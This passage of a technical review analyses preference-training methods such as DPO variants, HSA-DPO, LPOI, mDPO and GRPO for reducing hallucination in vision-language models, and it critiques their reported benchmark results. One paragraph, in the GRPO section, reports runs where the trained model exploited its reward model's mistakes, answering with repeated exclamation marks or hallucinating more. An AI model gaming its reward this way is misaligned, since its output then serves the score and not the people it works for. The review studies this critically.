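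Pesaran zadeh and colleagues did not test image ranking and text DPO together without the anchor. That test would be the most useful for judging the anchor, because text pairs introduce rejected responses, which can lower the probability of the chosen one. The closest evidence comes from mDPO, which did clearly worse without its anchor, but that test used a different model and two images instead of a ranked list.

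## Using how much worse a response is

A ranking records that caption C is worse than caption A, but not by how much. Putting the bicycles on the roof is a small error, while inventing a dog changes the scene. Suppose a judge scores the severity of the hallucinations in each caption and gives S a 0, A a 1 and C a 3. Plain DPO does not use these numbers and applies the same loss to the preference pairs S over A and S over C.

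### Three losses for two pairs

The simplest way to use severity is to multiply the implicit reward of the rejected response by its severity s:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}} = -\log\sigma\big(u(y_w) - s\,u(y_l)\big)$$

For S over A this is plain DPO, because s is 1. For S over C, the expression in brackets becomes u(S) − 3u(C).

Another option is to require a larger margin when the rejected response is much worse. This is DPO with an offset, from Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*:

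$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}} = -\log\sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l) - \Delta\big)$$

If Δ is the logarithm of the difference in severity, it is log 1 = 0 for S over A and log 3 = 1.10 for S over C. To reach the same loss, S must therefore lead C by 1.10 more than it leads A.

The third option is to train on the scores directly, with minus the severity as the reward in the RLHF objective. The exact solution to that objective makes the gap between two implicit rewards equal to the gap between the true rewards, so S should end up exactly 1 above A and 3 above C. For stored responses, a squared loss has this target:

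$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = \tfrac12\big[u(y_w) - u(y_l) - (s_l - s_w)\big]^2$$

The table shows the push on the rejected caption, in units of β. In the later state, the implicit reward is 1 for S and −1 for the rejected caption.

| Loss | A, at the start | C, at the start | A, later | C, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Weighted rejected response | −0.50 | −1.50 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
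| Offset (log of the difference) | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Squared loss on scores | −1.00 | −3.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Weighting pushes C down three times as hard as A at first, but later less than half as hard. If the reward of S stays at 0, the push on C becomes weaker than the push on A once the rejected caption's reward falls below −log 2, or about −0.69. DA-DPO's larger multiplier for easy pairs has a similar effect. An offset instead keeps the push on C stronger at every margin.

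Weighting also breaks DPO's derivation from the Bradley-Terry model, because the term β log Z(x) cancels only if both rewards have the same weight. In practice, the loss can now fall when both responses become less probable. With a weight of 3, lowering the rewards of S and C by 1 each increases the bracketed expression by 2. A weight below 1 has the opposite effect, which somewhat protects the chosen response from becoming less probable.

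Only the squared loss penalises a gap for being too wide. In the later state, S leads A by 2 when the target is 1, so training narrows the gap. The scale of the scores therefore matters. With β = 0.1, a target gap of 1 means that the probability of S relative to A should be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times what it was under the reference model. Doubling every severity score would square that factor.

### HSA-DPO

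In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced a weighted loss called hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO). They argue that plain DPO may fix a wrong colour while leaving an invented object in place.

Their data start with responses from the model they want to improve. For image descriptions, GPT-4 checks each sentence against existing annotations of the image's objects, attributes and relations. For reasoning questions, GPT-4V checks each sentence against the image itself. The judge names the type of error (object, attribute or relationship), explains it and rates its severity:

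- Minor (1): a wrong detail that barely affects the overall picture.
- Moderate (2): a noticeable mistake that still leaves the scene understandable.
- Major (3): a serious error or invention that changes how a reader understands the scene.

Xiao and colleagues then train an open model to make these judgements. When this model finds errors in a response, LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrites the response without them. The rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. They estimate that 16,000 pairs cost $600 this way, compared with $1,600 using GPT-4V and $4,800 using people.

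On a test set that the researchers labelled by hand, the detector correctly classified 87.3% of segments as hallucinated or not, compared with 63.3% for GPT-4V. The detector identified the type of error with 74.3% accuracy. In their main results, the researchers do not report the accuracy of the severity scores, although the loss uses these scores.

The weight for a response is its average severity over all T sentences, with accurate sentences counting as 0:

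$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

Dividing by the number of sentences stops long responses from getting large weights merely because they have more room for errors. But the weight will probably often be below 1. If the only error in a five-sentence description is an invented dog, rated 3, the weight is 3/5 = 0.6, so HSA-DPO initially pushes the description down less than plain DPO would. A one-sentence caption with a minor error gets a weight of 1. The weight therefore depends as much on the number of accurate sentences as on the seriousness of the errors.

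These are the results for two models, with plain DPO on the same pairs for comparison.

| Model and training | Object HalBench CHAIR_S | AMBER Hal | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat, none | 36.0% | 31.0% | 43% |
| DPO | 14.3% | 19.7% | 38% |
| HSA-DPO | 11.0% | 19.0% | 34% |
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 46.3% | 36.4% | – |
| DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 50% |
| HSA-DPO | 5.3% | 13.4% | 48% |

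HSA-DPO beat plain DPO in all six comparisons, which is some evidence of a real benefit, but the differences were small. For LLaVA-1.5, they amount to four of 300 descriptions on Object HalBench, about 21 of 1,004 responses on AMBER and two of 96 questions on MMHal-Bench. Most of the improvement came from plain DPO on the same pairs.

The drop from the untrained LLaVA-1.5 is harder to interpret because the table may compare models of different sizes. Its 36.4% AMBER rate for LLaVA-1.5 matches the one Qiu and colleagues give for the 7B version, but Yang and colleagues list the HSA-DPO model as 13B. Xiao and colleagues also report reductions of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER, but the figures in their table work out to 89% and 63%.

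If the weighting works as intended, severe errors should decline the most. GPT-4V's average severity rating of the responses, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 0.65 with DPO and 0.60 with HSA-DPO. This is an 8% reduction, while the AMBER hallucination rate fell by 14%, so there is no sign that training removed the worst errors in particular. The advantage over DPO might instead come from weights below 1, which help keep the chosen response probable. A run that gives every pair the average weight would test this.

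Finding the errors matters much more than weighting them. When Xiao and colleagues had the rewriting model correct responses without the detector's findings, CHAIR_S was 42.1%, compared with 5.3% for the full method. With coarser feedback from GPT-4V, it was 17.0%. Training also helped more with invented objects and wrong numbers than with relations and actions. They think this is partly because their data contained few relation errors, so a mistake like the bicycles on the roof would be among the hardest to remove.

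### OPA-DPO's sentence weights

OPA-DPO, the method of Yang and colleagues that fine-tunes on corrected responses before DPO, applies weights to individual sentences. GPT-4V scores each sentence from 4 (accurate) to 1 (completely wrong), and every token in the sentence gets the corresponding weight W:

$$\log\pi^{\text{hw}}(y\mid x) = \sum_i W_i \log\pi(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})$$

These weighted log-probabilities replace the ordinary ones when the loss compares a corrected response with the original.

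| Hallucination in the sentence | GPT-4V's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.5 |
| Minor | 3 | 2.0 |
| Major | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1.0 |

Yang and colleagues say they want to concentrate training on erroneous sentences, but the weights in their appendix are smallest for completely wrong sentences and largest for accurate ones. The high weight for accurate sentences may do little harm, since the same sentence usually appears in both responses and its effect largely cancels. But that doesn't explain why sentences with minor errors get twice the weight of completely wrong ones. Either the table lists the weights in reverse order or the method gives more weight to minor errors than to severe ones.

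The scale also ranks errors differently from HSA-DPO's, so severity scores from different studies are not interchangeable. In GPT-4V's instructions, a wrong count is an example of a score of 3 and a wrong relationship between objects is an example of a 2. Mentioning a third bicycle would therefore be a minor error, and placing the bicycles on the roof a major one.

Yang and colleagues removed the severity weights together with a second set of weights for sentences that misread the image. CHAIR_S rose from 13.0% to 17.0% for the 7B model and from 16.3% to 18.3% for the 13B model, and AMBER hallucination rates rose by one to two percentage points. Because both sets were removed at once, it is unknown how much of these increases came from removing the severity weights.

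### DPO with an offset

The general form of the offset is

$$\Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

where f is an increasing function and α sets the strength. With α = 0, the loss is plain DPO. The offset also has a probabilistic meaning. The Bradley-Terry model describes a judge who adds independent random noise (from a Gumbel distribution) to each reward and picks the higher total. The offset loss replaces the probability that the chosen response wins with the probability that it wins by more than Δ. Since this loss depends only on the difference between rewards, the normaliser still cancels.

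Amini and colleagues tested the method on text, using the logarithm as f. In one experiment, they trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier scoring the reviews from 0 to 2. The aim was to raise positive sentiment while keeping the KL divergence from the original model small, so they looked at the Pareto front, the runs that no other run beats on both counts. All the runs on the front used the offset when there were 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66% did when there were 7,500. When they trained another model to be less toxic, the share was 100% with 8,000 pairs and with an intermediate number, and 57% with 10,000.

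In the film experiment, the logarithm is negative when two scores differ by less than 1, which makes the required margin negative too. For a difference of 0.1, Δ is −2.3 and the initial gradient weight is 0.09 instead of 0.5. The method therefore nearly ignores near-ties, which are the most useful pairs according to AMP's first hypothesis. The logarithm also keeps models closer to the original than an unscaled offset does. Models trained with it reached a positive-sentiment rate of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while those trained without it reached that rate only at about 1.

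For summaries of Reddit posts, the offsets came from human quality ratings on a seven-point scale. The offset model beat the DPO model 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five levels of sampling randomness. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about five percentage points, so only the 62% result is clearly above 50%.

### Severity weights and margins on the same data

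*Beyond Seeing* compares weighting and margins on multimodal data. It uses 8,386 pairs that Xiao and colleagues released, and trains LLaVA-1.5-7B for one pass with β = 0.1. Two runs, plain DPO and HSA-DPO, use the pairs as they are. Two more add a margin and use versions of the data that AI judges have filtered and partly repaired. The judges get only instructions for the zero-shot version, and also see two worked examples in text for the two-shot version.

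The margin depends on the average severity S of the errors in the rejected response, which ranges from 1 to 3:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma\Big(u(y_w) - u(y_l) - \beta\lambda\,\frac{S}{3}\Big), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

This average includes only the errors, so adding an error can reduce it. A caption with one major error has a severity of 3, but adding a minor error lowers that to 2.

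| Training | Pairs | Object HalBench CHAIR_S | Object HalBench CHAIR_I | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.00% | 15.72% | 7.7% | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Plain DPO | 8,386 | 37.67% | 11.98% | 5.2% | 25.2% | 2.5% |
| HSA-DPO | 8,386 | 38.00% | 11.74% | 5.5% | 25.1% | 2.5% |
| Margin, zero-shot judges | 8,062 | 36.00% | 10.41% | 5.3% | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| Margin, two-shot judges | 7,874 | 40.33% | 12.81% | 5.6% | 26.9% | 2.7% |

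The comparison between plain DPO and HSA-DPO is the cleanest, because both runs use the same pairs and settings, and it shows practically no difference. If Object HalBench has its usual 300 descriptions, plain DPO produced 113 that contained a hallucination and HSA-DPO produced 114. On AMBER, plain DPO has the lowest CHAIR score, ties for the lowest Cog score and is within 0.1 points of the best hallucination rate.

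The zero-shot margin run has the best Object HalBench scores, but the margin is unlikely to be the reason. Multiplying it by β makes it so small that the margin runs are in effect plain DPO on different data. The scaled margin is 0.017 for S over A and 0.05 for S over C, which gives initial gradient weights of 0.504 and 0.512, compared with 0.5 for both pairs in plain DPO. To match the offset of 1.10 in the earlier example, λ would have to be about 22 times larger.

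The changes to the data are larger. The zero-shot judges rejected 568 pairs, of which 244 returned after repair. The two-shot judges rejected 1,254, of which 746 returned. The margin runs therefore differ from the plain DPO run in filtering, repair, loss and number of updates. The two margin runs share a loss but differ by 4.33 points of CHAIR_S, so changes to the data or chance can easily produce a gap as large as the 1.67 points by which the better one beats plain DPO.

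Each result comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval. With 300 descriptions, sampling error alone gives each CHAIR_S score a standard error of nearly three percentage points. *Beyond Seeing* therefore does not claim that severity-aware training is better overall. Running plain DPO on the 8,062 filtered pairs with several random seeds would separate the effect of the data from that of the margin, and a larger λ would test the margin more fairly.

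HSA-DPO also had a much smaller effect here than in the original study, where it lowered CHAIR_S to 5.3%. Plain DPO shows a similar gap (37.67% here against 6.7% there), so the cause is probably the model or the training settings, not the severity weights.

### Scoring a group of new responses

Online reinforcement learning can use graded differences without a stored ranking. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to a prompt during training, and a reward model scores them. Each response's advantage is its distance from the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation:

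$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A KL penalty usually limits how far the model moves. If the reward model scored the four motorhome captions 4, 3, 2 and −1, their advantages would be 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Caption C, which scored −1, gets the strongest push because it is so far below the others, a gap that a ranking would not show. The responses are also on-policy, which avoids training on reference answers that the model would hardly ever write.

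However, dividing by the standard deviation removes some of this information. Scores of 4.00, 3.99, 3.98 and 3.95 give the same advantages as scores with gaps 100 times as large. This version of GRPO uses the relative spacing of the scores within a group, but not how widely they are spread overall.

In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for this kind of training. Most reward models that output a number process each response separately, along with the image or video. Theirs puts the prompt and all the responses into one sequence, with a marker between responses, and a small network turns the model's internal vector at the end of each response into a score. This avoids processing the image or video again for each response, and the model was up to 3.9 times faster for four responses about a video. The model can use earlier responses when scoring later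 ones, but not the reverse, so the team shuffled the order of responses during training.

The reward model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 436,000 preference examples, 35% of which have more than two responses. It uses the best-against-the-rest loss, with its own scores in place of implicit rewards. In a smaller experiment, training with this loss gave an average score of 64.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 63.8% for Plackett-Luce. Most of the difference came from one image benchmark, and Plackett-Luce did slightly better on both video benchmarks.

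The loss trains the model to identify the best response, so the gap between two of these scores reflects the model's confidence that one response is better than the other. A large gap does not necessarily mean a severe error. If everyone agrees that a blue motorhome is worse than a white one, the gap can be large even though the mistake is minor. The model's preferences can also be wrong. The full reward model picked the best of four responses 62.5% of the time for images and 50.7% for videos, compared with 25% by chance.

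Yang, Ma and colleagues used it to train Molmo2-4B, an open multimodal model, with GRPO on 50,000 prompts and four responses to each. They compared it with a reward model that scores responses separately. GPT-4 judged the answers on all three benchmarks in the table.

| Reward model used in GRPO | WildVision win rate | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.6% | 92.4 | 3.98 |
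| Scores responses together | 60.2% | 97.0 | 4.25 |
| Scores responses separately | 55.8% | 91.6 | 4.17 |

Joint scoring did better on all three benchmarks, but its advantage was smallest on MMHal-Bench, the only one that focuses on hallucination. Its 0.08 lead there is well within the noise for 96 questions.

Separate scoring was also less stable. In two of four runs, the model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. One of these models answered every question with repeated exclamation marks, and the other's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. Yang, Ma and colleagues credit joint scoring for the stability of their own run. But none of the four runs used the same learning rate and KL penalty as that run, and the two that failed had a weaker KL penalty (0.02 against 0.05), which makes this kind of exploitation easier. Yang, Ma and colleagues also did not train a model with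 DPO on rankings from the same reward model, so the experiment can't show whether GRPO's use of score differences improves on a stored ranking.

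## Ranking images instead of responses

Most of the comparisons so far keep the image fixed and vary the response, and a model can often get these right without using the image. Suppose training on the motorhome captions makes "roof" less likely after "two bicycles on its". Caption S then becomes more likely relative to caption A and the loss falls, but the model has only learned a pattern in the wording. It will be wrong about photographs that do show bicycles on a roof.

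### Preferences learned without the image

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B with DPO on their Silkie pairs twice, once normally and once with the images removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same as the other or slightly better.

A weakness of the test is that ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score by only 0.17, which is within the noise, so there was little improvement to attribute to the images. Repeating the test with a training recipe that clearly reduces hallucination would be more informative.

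Other studies also find that models rely too little on the image. In *PEA-DPO*, Wu and Wang (2026) report that models often fail to distinguish an image from a version without its critical content. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images and texts that contradicted each other. Before DPO, the model strongly favoured the text in one input order and the image in the other. DPO on 1,834 pairs strengthened the preference for the text and slightly weakened the preference for the image.

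### Holding the caption fixed

mDPO adds a comparison in which only the image changes. Write u(y, m) for the implicit reward of response y given image m. For caption S, the full photograph m and a cropped version m′, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(u(S,m)-u(S,m')\big)$$

A general bias against "roof" no longer lowers the loss, because it raises both rewards equally and leaves the margin at 0. The loss falls only if the full photograph raises the caption's probability, relative to the crop, by more than it did under the reference model.

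Wang and colleagues describe the rejected image as a random crop of less than 20% of the original. This is presumably the share kept, because they also say the crop contains too little visual information. For the motorhome image, the crop might show a wheel and some of the street.

mDPO's improvement on Bunny is concentrated in one type of question. MMHal-Bench has 12 questions of each type, including some with a false premise, such as asking what colour an absent dog is. On these, Bunny averaged 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. They account for about half of mDPO's overall lead over DPO. For questions about attributes, however, the average fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO. Comparing a photograph with a small crop may teach the model to consult the image without teaching it to see details more accurately.

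LLaVA-v1.5-7B had an AMBER hallucination rate of 34.7% before training, 34.5% after DPO and 24.5% after mDPO, and its coverage hardly changed. Bunny's rate fell from 64.9% to 37.7% with mDPO, but its coverage also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%, so part of that improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects. On MMHal-Bench, experts judged Bunny's answers with mDPO at least as good as its answers with DPO in 89% of cases.

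The choice of rejected image strongly affects results. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combines an image comparison with comparisons of whole responses, segments and tokens. The table gives CHAIR_S on Object HalBench for different rejected images in the two studies.

| Rejected image | mDPO, Bunny-v1.0-3B | CHiP, LLaVA-1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random other image | 40.7% | 10.9% |
| Black image | – | 9.4% |
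| Rotated original | – | 7.8% |
| Standard augmentation (MoCo v2) | 32.3% | – |
| Crop, 20–50% | 33.7% | – |
| Crop, 0–20% | 27.0% | – |
| Crop, size not specified | – | 5.8% |
| Original with added noise | – | 4.9% |

Random images did worst in both studies. Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of noise and got the best results with an intermediate amount. They suggest that too little noise makes it unclear which image is better, while too much makes the choice too easy. Choosing between close and distant captions involves a similar trade-off, and a ranking of images could include images with several degrees of damage.

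### How LPOI builds and uses a ranking

LPOI turns mDPO's comparison of two images into a ranking. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues prepare each training example as follows:

1. **Find an object.** A small object detector, Grounding-DINO-Tiny, draws boxes around objects in the image. LPOI first looks for an object named in the first sentence of the chosen response, then for one in the question, and then for one in the rest of the response.
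2. **Mask it in steps.** In a list of L images, image k has a share (k − 1)/(L − 1) of the box masked, starting from the side closest to the edge of the image. A red circle draws attention to the masked area.
3. **Check the last image.** Idefics2-8B judges whether the chosen response is still correct when the mask covers the whole box. If so, LPOI tries another object.

Training then keeps the chosen response fixed and teaches the model to rank the images. With x now standing for the question alone, the implicit reward for image k is

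$$u_k = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_k,x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_k,x)\big]$$

and the loss is the Plackett-Luce loss over images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{images}} = -\log\prod_{k=1}^{L}\frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{L}e^{u_j}}$$

The full LPOI loss adds ordinary DPO on the two responses and mDPO's anchor loss.

Suppose the response is caption S and LPOI masks the bicycles in a list of five images. At the start of training all the rewards are 0, so the 120 possible orders are equally likely and the loss is log 120, or 4.79. The table shows the push on the caption's log-probability for each image, in units of β, at the start and later in training.

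| Share of the box masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push at the start | +0.80 | +0.55 | +0.22 | −0.28 | −1.28 |
| Later reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Push at that point | +0.57 | +0.28 | +0.06 | −0.19 | −0.72 |

By the later point, the loss has fallen to 2.79. The strongest push is always to make the caption less probable for the image with no visible bicycles.

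Pesaran zadeh and colleagues say that this makes the caption's probability rise with the object's visibility. But as with captions, the loss ranks how much the probabilities have changed from the reference model's, not the probabilities themselves. Even if the reference model already gives the caption a much lower probability when the mask covers the bicycles, the loss still starts at 4.79 and training favours widening the difference.

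### Is a caption half true when half the object is visible?

Each caption in a caption chain contains more errors than the one above it, but masking more of an image in LPOI does not necessarily make the caption less accurate. With a quarter of the box masked, both bicycles may still be easy to recognise, in which case caption S is entirely true. With half of it masked, one bicycle might disappear, or both might remain partly visible. If the mask instead covers half of the motorhome, the other half still shows that it is white.

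The visual evidence declines steadily across the ranked images, though the caption does not become steadily less true. The ranking makes sense if it represents how confident the model should be, but a sensible viewer's confidence need not fall at every step. Photographs often contain partly hidden objects, and a model should still mention a person whose legs are behind a table. The results show no clear sign of excessive caution, since AMBER coverage with LPOI is within about 1.3 percentage points of coverage with mDPO for all three base models. A test on partly hidden objects would be more convincing.

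Even the last image in the list may not make the caption false. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can sometimes infer the hidden object from its surroundings, so they add the red circle and the check. Removing the check makes little difference. Idefics2-8B's CHAIR_S rises from 5.3% to 6.0%, or by two of 300 descriptions, and its MMHal-Bench hallucination rate falls from 36% to 35%.

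Keeping the caption fixed also creates a new shortcut. The model could learn to make any caption less probable when the image has a large mask, whether or not the mask hides something the caption mentions. To rule this out, training could include a caption that becomes the better one when the bicycles disappear, such as "A white motorhome is on a street with nothing on its back."

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this kind. An image editor changes one detail of a photograph, and a language model makes the matching change to the caption, so each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other. The edited images resemble the originals much more closely than images generated from text do, with an average CLIP similarity of 94.7 compared with 72.9. Using the edited images raised mDPO's average score over five benchmarks from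 61.6 to 62.0 for one model and from 65.7 to 66.2 for another.

Repeatedly editing an image could produce a chain of images, similar to a caption chain. The first edit might paint the motorhome blue, and the second might also add a third bicycle. Caption S would describe each new image less accurately than the one before.

In a similar approach, Blume and colleagues turned caption chains into yes/no questions about a video and trained the model to answer "no" more confidently when the questions contained more errors. These grades are also debatable, since "no" is already the right answer to a question with one error. Adding these questions to multiple-choice training raised PerceptionLM's accuracy on a caption-matching test from 62.6% to 64.3%.

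### LPOI's results

Pesaran zadeh and colleagues trained three base models on 10,000 preference pairs, and trained DPO and mDPO on the same data for comparison.

| Model and training | Object HalBench CHAIR_S | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, none | 49.7% | 2.02 | 65% | 31.9% | 49.8% |
| DPO | 42.3% | 2.00 | 69% | 33.7% | 53.2% |
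| mDPO | 30.7% | 2.40 | 59% | 27.5% | 52.5% |
| LPOI | 24.3% | 2.40 | 59% | 26.4% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, none | 44.3% | 2.09 | 64% | 30.2% | 51.0% |
| DPO | 38.3% | 2.36 | 61% | 31.8% | 54.3% |
| mDPO | 33.3% | 2.50 | 57% | 25.0% | 52.6% |
| LPOI | 24.3% | 2.54 | 57% | 22.3% | 52.9% |
| Idefics2-8B, none | 6.3% | 2.62 | 43% | 7.6% | 36.5% |
| DPO | 6.0% | 2.48 | 45% | 8.1% | 37.4% |
| mDPO | 7.3% | 2.80 | 40% | 6.2% | 37.7% |
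| LPOI | 5.3% | 2.88 | 36% | 5.7% | 36.4% |

For the two LLaVA models, LPOI improves on mDPO mainly on Object HalBench, where it produced 19 fewer hallucinated descriptions out of 300 with the smaller model and 27 fewer with the larger one. On MMHal-Bench, the two methods have the same hallucination rates and nearly the same scores. This pattern is consistent with LPOI's method of hiding whole objects, which should reduce invented objects more than errors in colour, count or position.

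LPOI's advantage over mDPO may come from something other than the ranking, since LPOI also targets a relevant object, circles it in red and checks the last image. In a separate comparison on Idefics2-8B, the red circle reduced the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 40% to 35%, about as much as LPOI's whole lead over mDPO for that model. With a list of three images, LPOI also had the same CHAIR_S as mDPO, 7.3%. Comparing against a list of two, with only the original image and the fully masked one, would show how much the intermediate images help, but the experiments start at three.

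When each method had the same 20 hours of training, Idefics2-8B's CHAIR_S was 6.0% with DPO, 8.7% with mDPO and 5.3% with LPOI. On MMHal-Bench, mDPO had a hallucination rate of 42%, with about four more hallucinated answers than LPOI. LPOI therefore still leads when training time is equal, but only by a small margin. Preparing the images takes about five and a half more hours for 10,000 examples, nearly all of it for the check.

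In the human evaluation, three crowd workers compared responses to each of 80 image-question pairs, half from AMBER and half from Object HalBench. They preferred LPOI's responses to those of both DPO and mDPO. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. The workers judged only responses from Idefics2-8B. With 40 pairs per benchmark, a preference rate of 50% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points.

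### Several rejected images without an order

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, also use several rejected images but don't rank them. Their method, MISP-DPO, selects three photographs that differ from the original in different ways, then applies a best-against-the-rest loss. Using more than three rejected images brought no further benefit, and using five gave worse results on one benchmark.

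LLaVA-1.5-7B had an MMHal-Bench hallucination rate of 51% before training, 38% with DPO, 36% with DPO and three random images, and 32% with MISP-DPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from DPO on the responses. mDPO only reduced the rate to 50%, and its average improvement across benchmarks was smaller than DPO's for all three models in the study. These mDPO results contradict those of Wang and colleagues and of Pesaran zadeh and colleagues. The settings may explain some of the difference, because Li, Wang and colleagues ran mDPO with its original settings, including a β of 0.1, but used a β of 0.5 for their own method. Deng and colleagues found that mDPO did better than DPO on average on two other recent models. The benefit of an image comparison evidently depends on the model and the training recipe.

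### The normaliser no longer cancels

Comparing images also undermines the derivation of DPO. In the Plackett-Luce derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, the normaliser cancels because every response answers the same prompt. When the images differ, each has its own normaliser, and the difference in reward becomes

$$r(m,x,y)-r(m',x,y)=u(y,m)-u(y,m')+\beta\log\frac{Z(m,x)}{Z(m',x)}$$

mDPO drops the last term, and LPOI makes the same simplification at every stage of its ranking. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* and Deng and colleagues both criticise this. The missing term acts like an unknown offset that varies from one example to the next.

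Deng and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the missing term by replacing comparisons between responses with comparisons between images. The average score fell by 1.97 points with generated images and by 0.56 with edited ones. But this change also removes the comparison between a right and a wrong response, so the missing term may not explain the whole drop.

SymMPO, the method in the first of these papers, avoids the problem by returning to response pairs. It takes two similar images, each with its correct response, and trains the model to prefer the correct response for each image. Deng and colleagues instead put both images into one prompt and tell the model which one to describe. The normaliser cancels in both methods.

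In Deng and colleagues' tests with generated images, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave averaged 60.3 with DPO, 61.6 with mDPO, 61.5 with a reduced version of SymMPO and 62.8 with their own method. mDPO did as well as the reduced SymMPO despite its less rigorous loss, so omitting the missing term probably does limited harm in practice.

### Training the vision encoder

Training a model to use the image helps only if its vision encoder preserves the relevant details. Developers often freeze the encoder during preference training. If its vectors don't record whether the bicycles are on the roof or on the back, the language model can only use the captions' wording to learn which one to prefer.

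Blume and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on caption chains with the encoder either frozen or trainable. These are the results on PE-Video.

| Training | Relevance: frozen | Relevance: trained | Descriptiveness: frozen | Descriptiveness: trained | Order of events: frozen | Order of events: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 7.31 | 7.34 | 7.24 | 7.25 | 7.64 | 7.62 |
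| DPO, top two captions | 7.33 | 7.35 | 7.23 | 7.25 | 7.61 | 7.60 |
| Plackett-Luce | 7.34 | 7.46 | 7.25 | 7.40 | 7.64 | 7.75 |

Ranking scores 0.01 higher than DPO on relevance when the encoder is frozen and 0.11 higher when it is trained. Training the encoder barely affects fine-tuning or DPO, so the extra trainable parameters alone do not explain the improvement.

Blume and colleagues conclude that ranking teaches the encoder to pick up finer details. One possible reason is that a full chain contrasts several details of each video, while the top two captions differ in only one. Here too, the benefit may come from the number of captions rather than their order. Running the best-against-the-rest loss with both a frozen and a trained encoder would help separate these explanations.

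The differences are also small, and the ablation covers only one model. Fu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training the encoder of LLaVA-1.6-7B. With DPO, training it lowered CHAIR_S from 11.0% to 10.1% but raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 43.8% to 44.8%. With CHiP, it lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 24.5% to 22.1%, but coverage fell from 57.8% to 54.9% and the MMHal-Bench rate rose from 39.6% to 43.8%. They suspect that CHiP's many objectives interfere with the encoder's matching of images to text. They did not train on full rankings, so their results don't directly contradict those of Blume and colleagues.

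*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) tests the encoder more directly. It detaches the encoder after training and measures how well a linear classifier can recognise the contents of ImageNet photographs from the encoder's output alone. Applying this method to encoders trained on pairs and to encoders trained on full caption chains, with an added test of details such as colour, number and position, would show whether graded data improve the encoder's representation of images or only the model's descriptions of them.

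## How far hallucination falls

AMP with four levels of MEG data cut the hallucination rate of LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 61% to 35% on MMHal-Bench and from 32% to 20% on MRHal-Bench (cumulative), the two hallucination benchmarks its paper emphasises. The table shows the results Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, along with those of two other preference-trained models, Silkie and FGAIF.

| Model | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | MRHal-Bench rate (cumulative) | MRHal-Bench rate (mean) |
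|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 2.01 | 61% | 32% | 29% |
| AMP 7B, MEG data | 3.17 | 35% | 20% | 15% |
| AMP 7B, IG data | 3.12 | 41% | 22% | 13% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 2.44 | 53% | 29% | 27% |
| AMP 13B, MEG data | 3.23 | 34% | 15% | 11% |
| AMP 13B, IG data | 3.18 | 36% | 22% | 20% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.70 | 46% | 27% | 21% |
| Silkie | 3.02 | – | 30% | 29% |
| FGAIF | 3.09 | 36% | 30% | 31% |

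Sampling error can't explain drops this large. With MEG data, the 7B model's hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench fell from about 59 to 34 out of 96, a drop of nearly four standard errors. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars because they thought these would take too much computation, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

### Why the comparison with Silkie and FGAIF is weak evidence

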